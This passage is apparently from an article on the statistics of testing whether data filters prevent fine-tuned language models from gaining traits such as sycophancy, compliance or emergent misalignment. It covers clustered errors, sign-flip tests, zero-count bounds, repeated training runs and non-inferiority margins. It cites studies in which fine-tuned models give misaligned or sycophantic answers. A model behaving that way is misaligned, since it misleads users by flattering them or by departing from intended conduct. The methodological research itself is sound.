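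The value r = 0.2 is a guess. It implies that the true rates for individual questions vary around 13.94% with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, which seems plausible for questions on different subjects. With r = 0.05, the difference would be 3.4 standard errors. Developers can estimate r from their own results by comparing the rates for different questions.

With so few questions, the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors is also too low. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent measurements are approximately normally distributed. *Position* (2025), a paper about error bars on small benchmarks, advises against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. For eight questions, the t-distribution, which accounts for uncertainty in the estimated spread, gives a threshold of 2.36 standard errors.

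Xiao and Aranguri have stronger evidence because they used 120 prompts. They report 95% intervals from resampling prompts, which is a suitable method, but the intervals are about as narrow as 12,000 independent answers would give, which would be surprising unless all 120 prompts had nearly the same compliance rate. Even with r = 0.2, the difference between random removal (6.67%) and their filter (2.86%) would still be about three standard errors.

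### More questions or more answers

With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of a measured rate is

p(1 − p)/n × [r + (1 − r)/K]

More answers reduce only the term (1 − r)/K. More questions reduce everything. The table shows the effect for a rate of 13.94% and r = 0.2:

| Questions | Answers to each | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
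| 8 | 10 | 80 | 29 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 38 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 40 | 5.5 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 286 | 2.0 |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | 800 | 1.2 |

Sampling 1,000 answers to each of the eight questions instead of 100 would hardly improve the test, but spreading the original 800 answers over 80 questions would cut the standard error by almost two-thirds. The new questions need to differ in substance, because 80 rewordings of eight questions would still form eight clusters.

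Developers can also gain precision without adding questions by comparing the models question by question. A provocative question tends to raise the rate in both models, so subtracting one model's rate from the other's on each question cancels much of the variation between questions. Miller recommends this whenever two models answer the same questions. If the models' true rates have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the standard error of the difference in the finance test falls from 6.2 to 4.9 points, and the gap rises from 1.8 to 2.3 standard errors. With a correlation of 0.8, the gap would be 2.9 standard errors.

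A sign-flip test makes the same comparison without assuming a normal distribution. If the choice of filter had no effect, each question's difference would be as likely to favour one model as the other. Eight questions allow 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs. If the filtered model did better on every question, only that pattern and the opposite one would be as extreme, so the p-value would be 2/256, or about 0.008. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that runs this test and can also calculate intervals by resampling whole questions.

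Before running a test, developers can calculate how many questions they need. Miller's formula for a question-by-question comparison, with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 5% level, is

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' true rates, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of single answers to a given question. With the values assumed for the finance test and a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference of 5 points requires 423 questions with one answer each, 94 with ten answers each, or 61 with 100 answers each. Ten answers per question is a reasonable compromise if good questions are hard to write. Emergent-misalignment studies often have fewer questions. In *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) found that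 many use about 50 and some fewer than ten.

### When no answer shows the trait

The LLM judge's filter reduced misalignment in the finance test to 0 answers out of 800. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for this result, as if the test had proved that the model is never misaligned. Resampling the answers also gives a standard error of zero, because every resample contains only aligned answers.

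A more useful calculation finds the highest true rate that could still plausibly produce no misaligned answers. With N independent answers, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

which is close to 3/N when N is large. For 800 independent answers, the bound is about 0.4%. For 38, it is nearly 8%. If the answers to each question were always all aligned or all misaligned, the test would contain only eight independent observations and the bound would be 31%.

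When no answer shows the trait, developers cannot estimate r, so they cannot tell which of these bounds is right. They can use the r from the random-removal run, although r may be different at very low rates. The safest way to support a claim about a rare behaviour is to ask many different questions. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 questions with one answer each, and none of the answers can show the trait.

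### Repeating the training run

The uncertainty discussed so far comes only from testing two particular models. Accounting for it is enough for a claim about those models, but a claim about the filter must also account for random variation in training. Training the same model twice on the same data gives different results if the order of the examples or the starting values of a LoRA adapter change.

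Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for every filtering condition, combining four initialisations with three orders of the data. Epifano trained three. Neither Xiao and Aranguri nor Kowal and colleagues report repeated runs. Kowal and colleagues mention error bars for the OASST1 results but do not state what these measure, so readers cannot tell whether the fall in the evil score from 2.3 to 0.8 is larger than the variation between runs. The finance test also appears to have used one model per condition.

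Xiao and Aranguri's three random-removal runs removed different numbers of pairs. The intervals for the highest rate (8.18% ± 0.49) and the lowest (6.67% ± 0.45) do not overlap, so either the runs really differed or the intervals are too narrow. The three rates had a mean of 7.21% and a standard deviation of 0.84 points. The filtered model's rate of 2.86% is far lower, but with only three runs to estimate the spread, a t-test for one new run gives p ≈ 0.046, which is only just significant.

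The next table adds this source of uncertainty to the finance test, assuming that rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. It compares the models question by question, with a correlation of 0.5:

| Test for each model | Training runs per condition | Standard error of the difference (points) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 questions, 100 answers each | 1 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
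| 8 questions, 100 answers each | 5 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| 80 questions, 10 answers each | 1 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 80 questions, 10 answers each | 5 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The test needs enough training runs and enough questions, because more of one cannot make up for too few of the other. Developers who can do only a few runs should divide them between the filtered and random-removal conditions. If they repeat only the filtered run, the comparison depends on a single random-removal run, which may score unusually high or low by chance. Each random-removal run should also remove a new random set of examples.

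### Why "no significant difference" is not prevention

Suppose a model gives sycophantic answers 3% of the time before fine-tuning and 7% after fine-tuning on filtered data. If the standard error of the difference is 4 points, the increase is not significant. Developers might then report that the fine-tuned model is no more sycophantic than the original, although its rate may well have doubled. Smaller tests are more likely to miss an increase like this.

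To support a claim of prevention, the test must be able to rule out an increase that matters. Developers first choose a margin, which is the largest increase they would accept. They then calculate a one-sided 95% upper limit for the true increase:

upper limit = measured increase + 1.645 × standard error

They can claim that the trait did not increase by more than the margin only if the upper limit is below it. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and the two-sided version is an equivalence test. Here are three invented results with a margin of 2 points:

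| Measured increase (points) | Standard error | Upper limit | Significant increase? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.0 | 10.6 | No | Not shown |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | No | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

In the bottom row, training made the model slightly more sycophantic, but by less than the developers had agreed to accept. They should report both facts.

A narrower margin requires more questions. If both models show the trait 3% of the time and the other assumptions stay the same, a test with ten answers per question needs about 160 questions to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 points, and about 650 with a margin of 1 point. Neither figure includes the variation between training runs.

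The margin also has to be small compared with the increase the filter was supposed to prevent. Xiao and Aranguri's filter prevented most of the increase in compliance, but not all of it. Their filtered model had compliance of 2.86%, compared with almost zero before preference training, so it fails with a margin of 1 point. It would pass with a margin of 5 points, but that is about two-thirds of the increase without the filter, so a poor filter could pass too.

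Harmless fine-tuning can also raise the trait by as much as a narrow margin allows. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular but innocuous aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on toilet humour and similar themes instead gave 4.5%. If developers expect drift like this, they can compare the filtered model with one fine-tuned on harmless data, instead of with the model before fine-tuning. They must then claim only that the filtered model shows no more of the trait than harmless fine-tuning would have produced.

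### What to fix before looking at the results

If developers choose the margin after seeing the results, they can set it just above the upper limit and always pass. Other choices leave similar room. Before testing the filtered model, developers should write down:

- the outcome: the questions, the judge, its rubric, the score that counts as showing the trait, and which answers to exclude
- the filter's cutoff
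- the comparison run, and the number of training runs per condition
- the margin

The definition of the outcome can change a result considerably. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges, and varied whether an answer exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, got qualitatively the same results with slightly higher and lower thresholds. Varying the threshold in this way is a useful check to report alongside the main analysis. Rules for excluding answers can also affect the result. None of the non-zero rates in the finance test corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 800, so the researchers probably left some out, perhaps because they were incoherent. A filter that makes a model less coherent could appear to reduce the trait if the excluded answers would otherwise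 have shown it.

If developers test three filters at three cutoffs, they make nine comparisons with random removal, any of which could come out significant by chance. Holm's method, which Chandrahas's software includes, corrects for this by requiring the smallest of the nine p-values to be below 0.05/9, or 0.0056, the next below 0.05/8, and so on. A sign-flip test with eight questions cannot give a p-value below 0.0078, so no result would be significant after the correction, however well the filters worked.

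### Matching the claim to the evidence

Gupta and colleagues argue that the evidence a study needs depends on what it claims, and that claims about causes need more than claims about behaviour. For filtering, the possible claims form a ladder from the easiest to support to the hardest:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The kept data scores lower on the trait direction | The scores |
| The filtered model has a lower projection than a random-removal model | Both models' projections on the same prompts |
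| The filtered model shows the trait less often than the full-data model on this test | A behavioural test of both, with standard errors that allow for clustering |
| Removing these examples reduced the trait more than removing random ones | Several runs of each kind, and a test with few shared ingredients |
| The reduction holds in other contexts | The same comparison on prompts near to and far from the training data, with several system prompts |
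| The model shows no more of the trait than before training, within a stated margin | An upper limit below a margin set in advance, in every context that the claim covers |

Only the last claim describes complete prevention. A filter shown only to beat random removal can still be worth using, but developers should write that it "reduced" the trait.

A short report on an invented sycophancy filter could read:

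> Before training, the developers fixed the test, the judge, the cutoff and a margin of 2 percentage points for any increase in sycophantic answers. From a dataset of 50,000 examples, they removed the 4,000 with the highest projection differences and trained five models on the rest. They trained five more models, each after removing a different random selection of 4,000 examples. Each model answered 200 new questions ten times, and a judge that had no part in building the filter scored the answers. The rate of sycophantic answers was 3.1% before training, 14.2% after random removal and 3.6% after filtering. Filtering therefore lowered the rate by 10.6 points compared with random removal (95% interval: 8.2 to 13.0). The increase over the untrained model was 0.5 points, with an upper limit of 1.7, which is within the margin. On 50 questions in the same format as the flagged examples, the rate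 rose from 3.3% before training to 6.0% after filtering, and the upper limit for this increase was 5.4 points, which is outside the margin. The developers therefore claim prevention only for ordinary questions. The projection on the trait direction also fell, which they report as a check on the filter and not as evidence of prevention.
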